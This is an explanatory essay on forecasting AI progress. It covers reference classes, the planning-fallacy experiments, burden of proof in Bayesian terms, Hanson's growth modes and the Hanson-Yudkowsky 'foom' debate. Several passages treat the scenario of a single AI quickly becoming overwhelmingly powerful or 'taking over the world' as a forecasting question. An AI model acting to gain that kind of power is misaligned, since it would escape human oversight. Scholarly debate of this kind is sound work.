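# Can the history of technology forecast AI? Reference classes, returns to research, and the burden of proof for sudden progress

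## Forecasting from similar cases, and what a burden of proof is

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with earlier technologies, past changes in economic growth or the evolution of the human brain to estimate when very powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve. They disagree about which comparisons are fair and who bears the burden of proof. Those who expect old trends to hold tend to think that anyone predicting a sharp break needs strong evidence. Their opponents often reply that this assumes the trends will continue, which is the point in dispute.

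Suppose that some measure of computing power has doubled every two years for decades. One forecaster extends the trend and predicts that the measure will be 32 times higher in ten years. Another objects that human engineers produced the whole trend, and that growth will speed up once machines do the research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, wrote out almost this exchange about computer chips. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, sides with the second forecaster but concedes that anyone can count transistors, whereas nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design, on which the second forecaster's explanation relies.

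The second forecaster's idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now means rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Yudkowsky points out that this is a narrower thesis than the claim that the economy as a whole will speed up. An economy might double every few months because cheap computers do human-level work, even if no machine were smarter than the smartest person.

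### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year of good progress he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he made his own guess, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's, and the book took eight more years to finish.

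Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named these two ways of forecasting. The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from the causes and details of its own case, such as how many chapters remained and how long the first two had taken. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast based on the results of similar past cases rather than the details of the present one. The similar cases form a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within that class is its base rate (40% failure, for Fox's teams). Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers habitually treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios come out too optimistic.

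One anecdote proves little, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's numbers a fluke. Experiments are stronger evidence. The two that people in the AI debate usually cite are by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Planning Fallacy*, gives the figures. In one, people who were asked to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail made the forecast worse. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, but they had not used that experience in their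 forecast.

An earlier set of studies complicates this lesson by showing that inside views can be badly biased and still contain a good deal of information. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even when the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half met their worst-case date. But students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a high correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

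In another experiment, the same researchers gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete an hour-long computer tutorial. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and a third group also described how they might end up finishing the tutorial at that usual time.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
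|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled past work and connected it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past had almost no effect by itself. Connecting it to the task removed the optimism, but the individual forecasts were no more accurate, because as many were now too late as too early.

The popular advice to predict only from when you finished last time would have been even less accurate. These students said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies 12.7 days for those given two weeks. They had predicted 7.9 days and took 9.1. Buehler and colleagues therefore say that the students were right to be more optimistic than their record, but were too optimistic. Perhaps a one-hour tutorial was not much like the school assignments they had in mind.

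Forecasting from similar cases depends on how closely the new case resembles the past ones. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, explains that the base rate is a good guide to a student's homework because there are many past cases, and they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another. Presumably much the same causes are at work each time, so the forecaster need not understand them, just as someone who has drawn hundreds of balls from a barrel can forecast the next draw without knowing how the barrel was filled. More cases cannot make up for a lack of similarity, since even a thousand draws from one barrel reveal nothing about a different barrel. Forecasters disagree about whether AI has any reference class that is similar enough.

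Sometimes a forecaster also understands the causes well enough not to need similar cases. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started up in Chicago in December 1942. They drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. Before another pull, of twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Someone who knew only the results of the earlier pulls would have predicted that the level would settle again, but Fermi had a theory of neutrons and could calculate when the pattern would end. Yudkowsky does not claim to understand AI this well. He wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, so he hoped for rough conclusions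 at best.

People have since extended the term "outside view" to other kinds of reasoning, as *Inside/Outside View* (2021) notes. This is a wiki entry on LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of the argument about AI. The experiments support only the narrow meaning, a forecast from a class of similar cases.

### Burden of proof as arithmetic

In a courtroom the burden of proof falls on a party. In forecasting it is more useful to attach it to a claim, and to mean by it how strong the evidence must be to make the claim credible, given how probable the claim was beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then turns the burden into a number:

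odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

A claim that starts at a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Raising it to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, meaning evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, among 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If some kind of evidence turns up for 99% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones, it turns up for 99 of each, so a person who sees it should give the claim a 50% probability. Reaching 90% would take a ratio of 891. A claim that starts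 at 10% needs a ratio of only 9 to reach 50%. Much of the disagreement over who must prove what in AI forecasting is about the starting probability.

The ratio also shows why some impressive evidence gives no reason to change a forecast. If both forecasters with the graph expected a new AI model to beat its predecessor by the usual margin, neither should change their forecast when it does. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied, so two ratios of 10 make 100, but two charts of the same data count as one piece of evidence. Yudkowsky adds that very strong evidence should almost never appear on both sides of one question. He concludes that when history seems to contain equally powerful precedents for and against explosive growth, they cannot all be strong evidence about the same thing, and some of them probably concern different questions.

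In these terms the two views can work together. The base rate gives the odds before the evidence, and the details of the case give the likelihood ratios. Kahneman recommends much the same procedure and calls the base rate an anchor for further adjustment. In his example, the best first guess at the height of a woman in New York is the average for women in the city. That guess should rise if we learn that her son is the starting center of his high school's basketball team.

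Some people draw a stricter rule from the planning experiments, which is to use the base rate without adjusting it. This is sensible only if arguments about the details are nearly worthless in the field at hand. Students say "this time will be different" about as often when they will finish late as when they will finish early, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can be ignored. Fermi's calculation was much stronger evidence, because he would have been very unlikely to get that result if the reactor had not been about to sustain itself. For homework, experiments partly support the assumption that such arguments are nearly worthless.

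Predicting no change has no automatic advantage either, because "something will break this trend within thirty years" and "this trend will hold for thirty years" are both claims, and their probabilities add up to 100%. If most trends of that sort fail within thirty years, the person who predicts that this one will hold has the heavier burden of proof.

### Arrival, speed and discontinuity

A claim has to be definite before anyone can assign it a starting probability. "AI will take off" can mean at least three things: that powerful AI arrives soon, that progress becomes very fast, or that progress jumps above its earlier trend. The table gives invented scores for the best AI system in each year of three imaginary worlds. A score of 100 marks transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

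| Year | Steady world | Accelerating world | Jumping world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 | 512 |
| 6 | 64 | 5,040 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 128 | 40,320 | 2,048 |

In the steady world, the score doubles every year and passes 100 in year 7. The jumping world follows the same path until year 3, when a single new system multiplies the score by 32, and then returns to the old pace. The jump equals five doublings, or five years of progress at the old pace. A discontinuity is a single advance like this, far above the earlier trend, and its size is measured in the years of past progress it equals.

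The accelerating world has no such step. Its score doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and so on, so each year's growth factor is only somewhat larger than the last. By year 7, its best system scores almost 20 times as high as the jumping world's. Growth can therefore become extremely fast without a jump. The jumping world shows that a jump can also happen when growth is otherwise unremarkable. A world can reach a given score early without either one. If the steady world had started at 64 instead of 1, it would have passed 100 within a year.

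The accelerating world can also mislead anyone who measures jumps, because the size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. A forecaster who reports a jump therefore has to say which trend it departs from. In year 7, the score grows eightfold. That growth would take three years at year 1's rate of doubling, so it begins to look like a discontinuity, but it would take barely more than one year at year 6's sevenfold rate.

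Each of the three claims has its own starting probability and so its own burden of proof. For instance, a count of how often past technologies jumped is direct evidence about how likely a jump in AI is, but it doesn't show whether transformative AI will come in year 4 or year 7. A forecaster who shows that AI research is speeding up has given evidence for the claim in the middle column of the table, and someone who firmly rejects the claim in the right-hand column can consistently accept that evidence.

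## Farming and industry: Hanson's record of growth transitions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looks at economic growth over the past two million years, during which it has sped up enormously more than once. An explosion in growth looks unlikely if one extrapolates only from the past century, when world output grew by a few percent a year. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate, with fairly short transitions between them. His 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity* proposed these transitions as the reference class for a "singularity", a common name for a sudden transformation of the world by AI.

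### The record

Hanson's measure is world product, the value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded it before modern times, but the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence until recent centuries. Hanson took De Long's series and replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates, giving him 54 data points. He then looked for a few exponential curves, each growing at its own steady rate, whose sum matched the data. A fast-growing curve can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years, then overtake the rest within a few of its own doublings.

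Four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

The mode with the 58-year doubling time has no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it appeared only because the transition from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of curves to fit. He also tried a single hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking until output becomes infinite. The best-fitting one reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

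Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy didn't grow faster earlier is that a new mode of growth can't work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Even then, it begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside a slow economy. His best candidate for the sector that started industrial growth is organized science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. But fast-growing sectors are common, and nearly all of them slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

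### From old jumps to a new doubling time

If we treat the unnamed mode as part of one long industrial transition, the doubling time has fallen twice, first from 230,000 years to 860 (a factor of about 267) and then from 860 years to 15 (a factor of about 57). If the next fall is like one of these, the doubling time would drop from today's 15 years to about three weeks or about three months. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every three weeks grows about 170,000-fold.

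Hanson's published figures differ from these and from one another, mostly because he counted the jumps differently. When he used the sum of four curves, he kept the unnamed mode, which splits the 57-fold jump into jumps of 15-fold and 4-fold. He also added an earlier transition, to hunting from a mode before humans appeared in which the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, though he conceded that brain size is not directly comparable with output. From the four jumps, he derived new doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

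He preferred a formula that allows for slow transitions. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one, the formula combines them as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where the number a sets how abruptly the new economy takes over. With a = 1 this is the plain sum, a larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a just above zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor. For industry it was 0.094, and Hanson points out that better farming released workers for industry while industrial technology improved farming.

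This version needs no unnamed mode, but it assumes the industrial transition was only partly complete in 2000. Industry's full-speed doubling time is 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. The past jumps in this model were all between 140-fold and 250-fold, and dividing 6.3 years by them gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is fragile because the calculation starts from a growth rate that the world economy has never reached.

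His shorter statements vary too. A June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. The 2008 post gave "a week to a month" without a derivation. In the same year, Hanson wrote in an engineering magazine that each era had grown 60 to 250 times as fast as the last. The blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes the passage. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

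Hanson dated the next transition by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode had. The sum of curves then gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, and his preferred formula gave 1976 or 1996. Using the long growth of animal brains instead gave 2162 or 2072. Three of these dates had already passed when he published them, and he accepted that his method predicted timing less well than growth rates.

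People living just before such a transition might notice very little. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. The year before, the increase was under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. If this is right, steady growth today is poor evidence against a transition fifteen years away, because it is almost as likely with such a transition coming as with none.

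### Who gains from a transition

Hanson's outside view predicts enormous change, but he did not expect a single project to capture it. In the 2008 post he wrote that the next transition would alter the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly" and would take a few years at most. He therefore forecast very fast progress without a discontinuity. He also argued that with each new growth mode, pioneers have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else.

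One reason pioneers may have gained less from later transitions is that fewer generations fit into a doubling time. At 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting, 34 under farming and less than one under industry. If a pioneer's head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, the pioneer's descendants have had less and less chance to multiply and displace others. Hanson also thought that groups had become better at sharing information, so a new method could spread without its inventors replacing everyone else, and that groups had come to depend on one another more. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, whereas Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders. Hanson concluded that the record suggests only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

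This part of the argument is weaker than the part about growth rates. Hanson admits that the first reason depends on the length of a generation, and software can copy itself in far less than 25 years. A commenter on the post pointed out that farming and industry were hard to keep secret, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, which would undermine the point about shared information. Interdependence is then the strongest reason, since even a secretive AI developer has to buy chips and electricity from other firms.

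Yudkowsky rejected the choice of reference class altogether. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he used Hanson's post as an example of "reference class tennis", in which each side proposes a different reference class and neither can show that its own is right.

### An economy of copied workers

The growth record doesn't identify what could make an economy double in weeks, so Hanson turns to economics to look for a possible cause. In an earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that one new technology would probably not set off explosive growth, because production needs many inputs and the slowest to improve holds back the rest. If generating electricity became free, customers would still pay for transmission, which he said made up most of the price. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but training people who understood both computers and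 the business using them took as long as ever. A technology would have to improve almost every form of capital to escape these bottlenecks. He estimated from trends in saving and investment that the economy might reach a fast mode in about a century and a half. His announcement of the growth-mode idea, from the same month, suggested about 50 years.

Of the candidates, Hanson has written most about the emulated human brain. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, in the hope that the model would think and work as that person does. This would require good scans, good models of brain cells and a great deal of computing power, but not a theory of intelligence. Once one emulation could do a skilled job, a firm could run as many copies as its computers could handle. Trained people are the scarce input in Hanson's example of the computer business,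 and copying emulations would supply them as fast as factories produce goods.

In this picture the labor force no longer grows at the pace of human births and schooling. Workers build computers, the computers run more workers, and output can grow about as fast as industry can reproduce its own equipment. Competition among copies would push wages down toward the cost of running one. The subtitle of Hanson (2008), *Economics of the singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the "knowledge workers of the future" packed into skyscrapers by the billion. Many firms would own and hire such workers and buy from one another, so the picture fits with growth spread over a whole economy. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained on data, not scanned from brains, but the argument about copying applies to any software that can do a worker's job.

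Hanson's economic model of machine labor gives slower growth than his historical extrapolation. With cautious assumptions, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he put at 40%. The economy would then double about every two years. That would still be a transformation, but in the extrapolation the economy doubles every two weeks, about fifty times faster. Hanson acknowledged that it was hard to see in detail how an economy could grow that fast.

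### How much can so few cases support?

The estimated jump in growth rate from hunting to farming is based on very little data. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". He had two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. If there were four million people by 10,000 BC, the population doubled about every 220,000 years in the first period and every 250,000 in the second. The agreement is encouraging, but the genetic studies behind the estimates found only that exponential growth could not be rejected. If the same growth had taken a tenth of the time, the jump to farming would be 27-fold instead of 267-fold, and an equal jump from a doubling time of 15 years would give one of almost seven months instead of three weeks.

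Hanson also chose the modes after seeing the history. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, reviews earlier attempts of this kind in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). One was by François Meyer, who in 1947 picked out upswings in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Only the first and last resemble Hanson's. Hanson's own list has also changed. The paper has three economic modes, with animal brains as a forerunner, and the magazine article adds the growth of the universe. A longer list makes the pattern look better established, but the growth of the universe probably has little in common with the growth of an economy.

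Forecasts test a model better than its fit to past data does. Hanson fitted each model to the data up to 1900 and used it to predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. The sum of curves predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the true figure of 37. His preferred formula predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it placed the industrial takeover around 2060, whereas the same formula fitted to the full data placed it at 2020.

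The world economy has grown more slowly since 2000 than the preferred formula predicts. The formula puts growth at half of industry's full rate at the moment of takeover, so by 2020 the economy should have been doubling about every 13 years and speeding up. In Roodman's figures, it took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The same formula, which produced the two-week estimate, gave growth that was too slow for the twentieth century when fitted to earlier data.

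Roodman criticizes the theory behind the curves. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that the industrial economy already existed among our ape-like ancestors and has been doubling ever since. At 15 years per doubling, its output two million years ago would have been a fraction of one person's, with some 40,000 zeros after the decimal point. Hanson can reply that a new mode starts only when the economy is large enough, but then the formula only summarizes the data, without explaining when modes begin. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman adds that Hanson did not measure the quality of his fit systematically, and that he knows of no simple theory that produces growth in episodes. He also notes that Hanson's logic implies further transitions. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last, a mode that doubles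 in two weeks would give way to one that doubles in about three hours, and the series heads for infinity much as a hyperbolic curve does. Hanson thought an endless series unreasonable and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades.

Roodman's results partly support Hanson's claim that growth had separate modes. Roodman's model has growth accelerating smoothly, with random shocks. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he describes fitting it to the data up to 1700 and projecting forward. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. When he repeated the exercise from later starting points, he found that output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, and he concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past. Britain's record fits separate modes less neatly. Its output grew by about 0.6% a year from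 1476 to 1781, doubling about every 115 years, so it was growing faster than the farming rate long before the factories.

Even a loose pattern matters for the burden of proof. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any regular pattern. Some people demand exceptional evidence for transformative AI because it would interrupt constant growth. Karnofsky still thinks the existence of growth modes is enough to answer these people, because it shows that growth has not been constant over the long run.

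A rough calculation shows how large the remaining burden of proof is. Hanson's preferred model counts 8.9 doublings of output under hunting, 7.6 under farming and more than 9.2 under industry up to 2000, and there has been about one since. Over these roughly 27 doublings, a mode ended twice. If every doubling has the same chance of being the last in its mode, that chance is between 7% and 8%. The industrial mode then has about a 14% chance of ending within two more doublings, or about 40 years at the recent pace. At those odds of 1 to 6, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the probability to 50%.

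The answer depends on assuming a constant chance. A mode that has already lasted for many doublings may instead be likely to last for many more. A Pareto distribution, a standard way to describe quantities that are occasionally enormous, has this property. One version lowers the 14% to about 5% and raises the required likelihood ratio to about 20. Two completed modes are too few to show which assumption is better. Both percentages are for a transition from any cause, so the starting probability that AI causes one is lower.

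## Failed predictions of a new world, and the quarrel over which class applies

Hanson's growth modes are past events, but a LessWrong user called taw proposed judging belief in a coming singularity by the record of past predictions. In January 2010, as Yudkowsky reports in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, taw put this belief in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", gave the class a success rate of 0%, and concluded that people should dismiss the singularity out of hand.

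Even a perfect record of failure leaves some probability of success. A common rule of thumb puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1 in n + 2. Taw didn't count the failed predictions, but if there were 98, the chance would be 1%, and strong evidence could still raise it considerably. Dismissing the singularity out of hand therefore also requires assuming that no argument about AI could be that strong.

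The figure of 0% is doubtful too. Readers objected that farming and industry had each brought a new world. Taw answered that those changes were gradual, but this adds a condition that the original class did not contain. Failed predictions of human extinction are also weak evidence, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true.

A deeper problem is that taw's class measures how reliable prophets are, not how often the world changes. Suppose a new world arrives in one century out of fifty, and prophets announce one in every century. They are wrong 98% of the time, but the chance of a new world in any given century is still 2%. Their announcements have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they make them whether or not anything is coming. That record is a good reason to ignore prophets, but not to put the chance of a transition below the rate at which transitions have happened. People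 who forecast AI may be just as unreliable, but the history of overhyped AI research would be a fairer test of that than the history of religion.

### How similar do the cases have to be?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a thread on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) replied there that no past situation was similar enough to AI. An outside view, he wrote, needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning every case comes from the same source and no case affects another. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who tried to put a number on the date would fail.

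Hanson thought this far too strict. He suggested collecting every case in which someone predicted an event and said nothing like it had happened before. A researcher could count how many of those events occurred, measure how long they took, and adjust for other features of the predictions. Taw's 2010 reference class was similar, but taw stated the result without doing the count.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had invented the class after hearing the question, when he already had a fair idea of what the data would show. He asked why Hanson hadn't picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of "unprecedented" predictions exists, so a researcher would have to decide which ones count, and would probably remember the ones that supported the thesis. Kahneman didn't have to make that choice for his textbook, because the relevant class was obvious and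 he only had to ask Fox about it.

Hanson (2005) pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo's paper sets no such condition. He argued that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". As evidence he cited simple linear models, which add up a few weighted factors and often beat expert intuition.

That evidence comes from tasks with many known outcomes, which researchers needed in order to find out that the formulas predicted better. It doesn't show how a crude comparison performs on something new. Buehler's students would have made worse predictions for their computer tutorial if they had relied only on their record with other assignments. But Yudkowsky's condition would also rule out comparisons that work. Fox's curriculum teams can hardly have been identical draws from one source, and their record still gave a better forecast than anyone in the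 room did.

### The weak inside view

In June 2008 Yudkowsky presented his side of the argument as a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. The historical Plato had argued that life comes from death as waking comes from sleep, so souls must survive in the underworld. Yudkowsky's Plato adds that, because of research on the outside view, no one may point out the differences between dying and sleeping. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight, and how engineers could land a craft on the Moon at the first attempt if inside views never work. Plato has a good answer to the second question, which is that engineers' calculations have succeeded many times before, and that record justifies trusting the next one. So a method of reasoning can have a base rate even when the event it predicts has none.

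Later that year the two men argued at length on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast rise in one AI's ability that puts it far ahead of everything else. By Hanson's account, both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. He wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why such a jump was more likely than it seemed. Raising a probability from 1% to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.

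Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by how well people understand their causes. Engineers who understand every part of a Moon rocket can calculate its path in advance, while the manager of a new software project should go by the record of past ones. For something new that has different causes, he recommended the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster imagines the causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. Yudkowsky was willing to say that research would speed up if researchers' minds ran a million times faster, but not by how much.

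Hanson preferred to describe the choice as one between abstractions, meaning descriptions that keep some details and leave out others. A hammer's weight and volume matter for carrying it, while its length and conductivity matter for deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm. What counts as similar to a hammer therefore depends on the purpose. For forecasting AI, he trusted the abstractions of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had devised his own, which few others used.

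In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky asked how anyone knows which abstraction to use. Hanson had suggested "volume and mass" for judging how easy a tool is to carry, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still awkward to carry. We notice this by picturing someone trying to fit it into a toolkit, which is reasoning about causes. Choosing a reference class also requires reasoning about causes, so an outside view of AI already depends on an inside view. Yudkowsky thought that using the same word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and AI nearly settled the question before the argument began.

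Hanson answered with the rule that new ideas should be tested on familiar cases before being applied to distant ones. New theories are easy to invent, and only familiar cases provide enough data to weed out the bad ones. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he still calls this his main criticism of arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have worked for someone trying to foresee human intelligence before it existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. The rule can therefore miss the rare event that matters most. It may still be the best policy, because relaxing it to catch one such event also means accepting many false alarms.

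Hanson was also less confident in his own extrapolation than his critics sometimes suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of that outcome between a quarter and a half.

### Reference class tennis

By 2010 Yudkowsky's complaint was that people were using the outside view to end discussions. His argument in *Conversation-Halter* can be set out in steps:

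1. Experiments show that base rates beat detailed plans when the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble one another.
2. Self-improving AI does not resemble farming, industry or religious prophecy that closely.
3. So the experiments do not show that a base rate from any of these classes beats arguments about how AI works.
4. People can propose several classes that suggest different forecasts, and the past cases do not settle which class is right.
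5. So naming a reference class is no reason to stop considering other arguments about AI.

The claim about the experiments is fair, but the claim about resemblance is harder to judge. Hanson's cases differ greatly from one another. AI may differ no more from the steam engine than the steam engine does from the growth of animal brains. If so, Hanson's class passes Yudkowsky's own test, but a handful of such different cases can support only a very rough forecast.

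To show how easy the game is, Yudkowsky made up a class of his own.

| Player | Past cases | What the class suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will grow far faster |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the shift from evolution to human design | Forecasts that assume business as usual will be far too cautious |

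Whatever happens, one of the players can say afterwards that it resembled his class all along. Yudkowsky's own preference was to decline to play.

The classes conflict less than the game implies. Most predictions of a new world can be wrong even if growth speeds up on rare occasions, and people who extrapolate can be badly surprised each time it does. All three records could be accurate, because they concern different questions. They conflict only when someone uses one to rule out what another allows, as taw did.

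It follows from the steps that nobody should stop at a reference class, but not that people should fall back on causal reasoning, as Yudkowsky also advises, since causal reasoning about AI might be even worse. The character Plato makes this point at the end of Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue. Two people who argue about causes may agree more easily, but what they agree on may be foolish.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to halt the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for years. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to halt discussion, but insisted that the 2008 post had done so by treating objections as excuses. Hanson also denied that there are two separate kinds of view. He described a range from short inferences based on features whose value is widely known to long chains of inference about hidden workings. He proposed comparing abstractions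 by their reliability, ambiguity and track record, and asked Yudkowsky to do this for "intelligence" and "self-improving".

An exchange in the same comments, about whether visiting aliens would be peaceful, shows that the same data can support different forecasts. Hanson said the obvious reference class was past contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious outside view wasn't a trend line through those same contacts. By his account, they had become more peaceful as technology advanced, so the trend pointed to very peaceful aliens. He added that Hanson used much the same reasoning to expect AIs to trade with us.

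Fifteen years later, in August 2025, the LessWrong post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* continued the argument. It accepts base rates for ordinary careers and projects but says that AI may have left the domain where they are valid. That may be true, but people have said the same about many things, and the reference class Hanson proposed in 2005 would show how often they were right.

### Do causal models escape the problem?

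Yudkowsky contrasts two reasons for predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is that other people who drank it died. The other is that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles. The chemical explanation would work even if nobody had drunk hemlock before, but we trust it because chemists have tested their theories on many other molecules. No theory of self-improving AI has a comparable record of testing.

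Without one, a forecaster can choose among causal stories as freely as among reference classes. Yudkowsky admitted as much in a post on what he called underconstrained abstractions. His example was an economic theory in which people create new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. The number of possible combinations of N ideas is

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

which comes to 161,700 for only 100 ideas. The theory then needs only the fact that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other account with the same feature would fit history equally well, so the fit gives no support to the detail about threes. He thought this problem grew worse the further a subject was from the regular behavior of atoms. Hanson asked what followed from this, and whether Yudkowsky was claiming only that his own abstractions were just as good.

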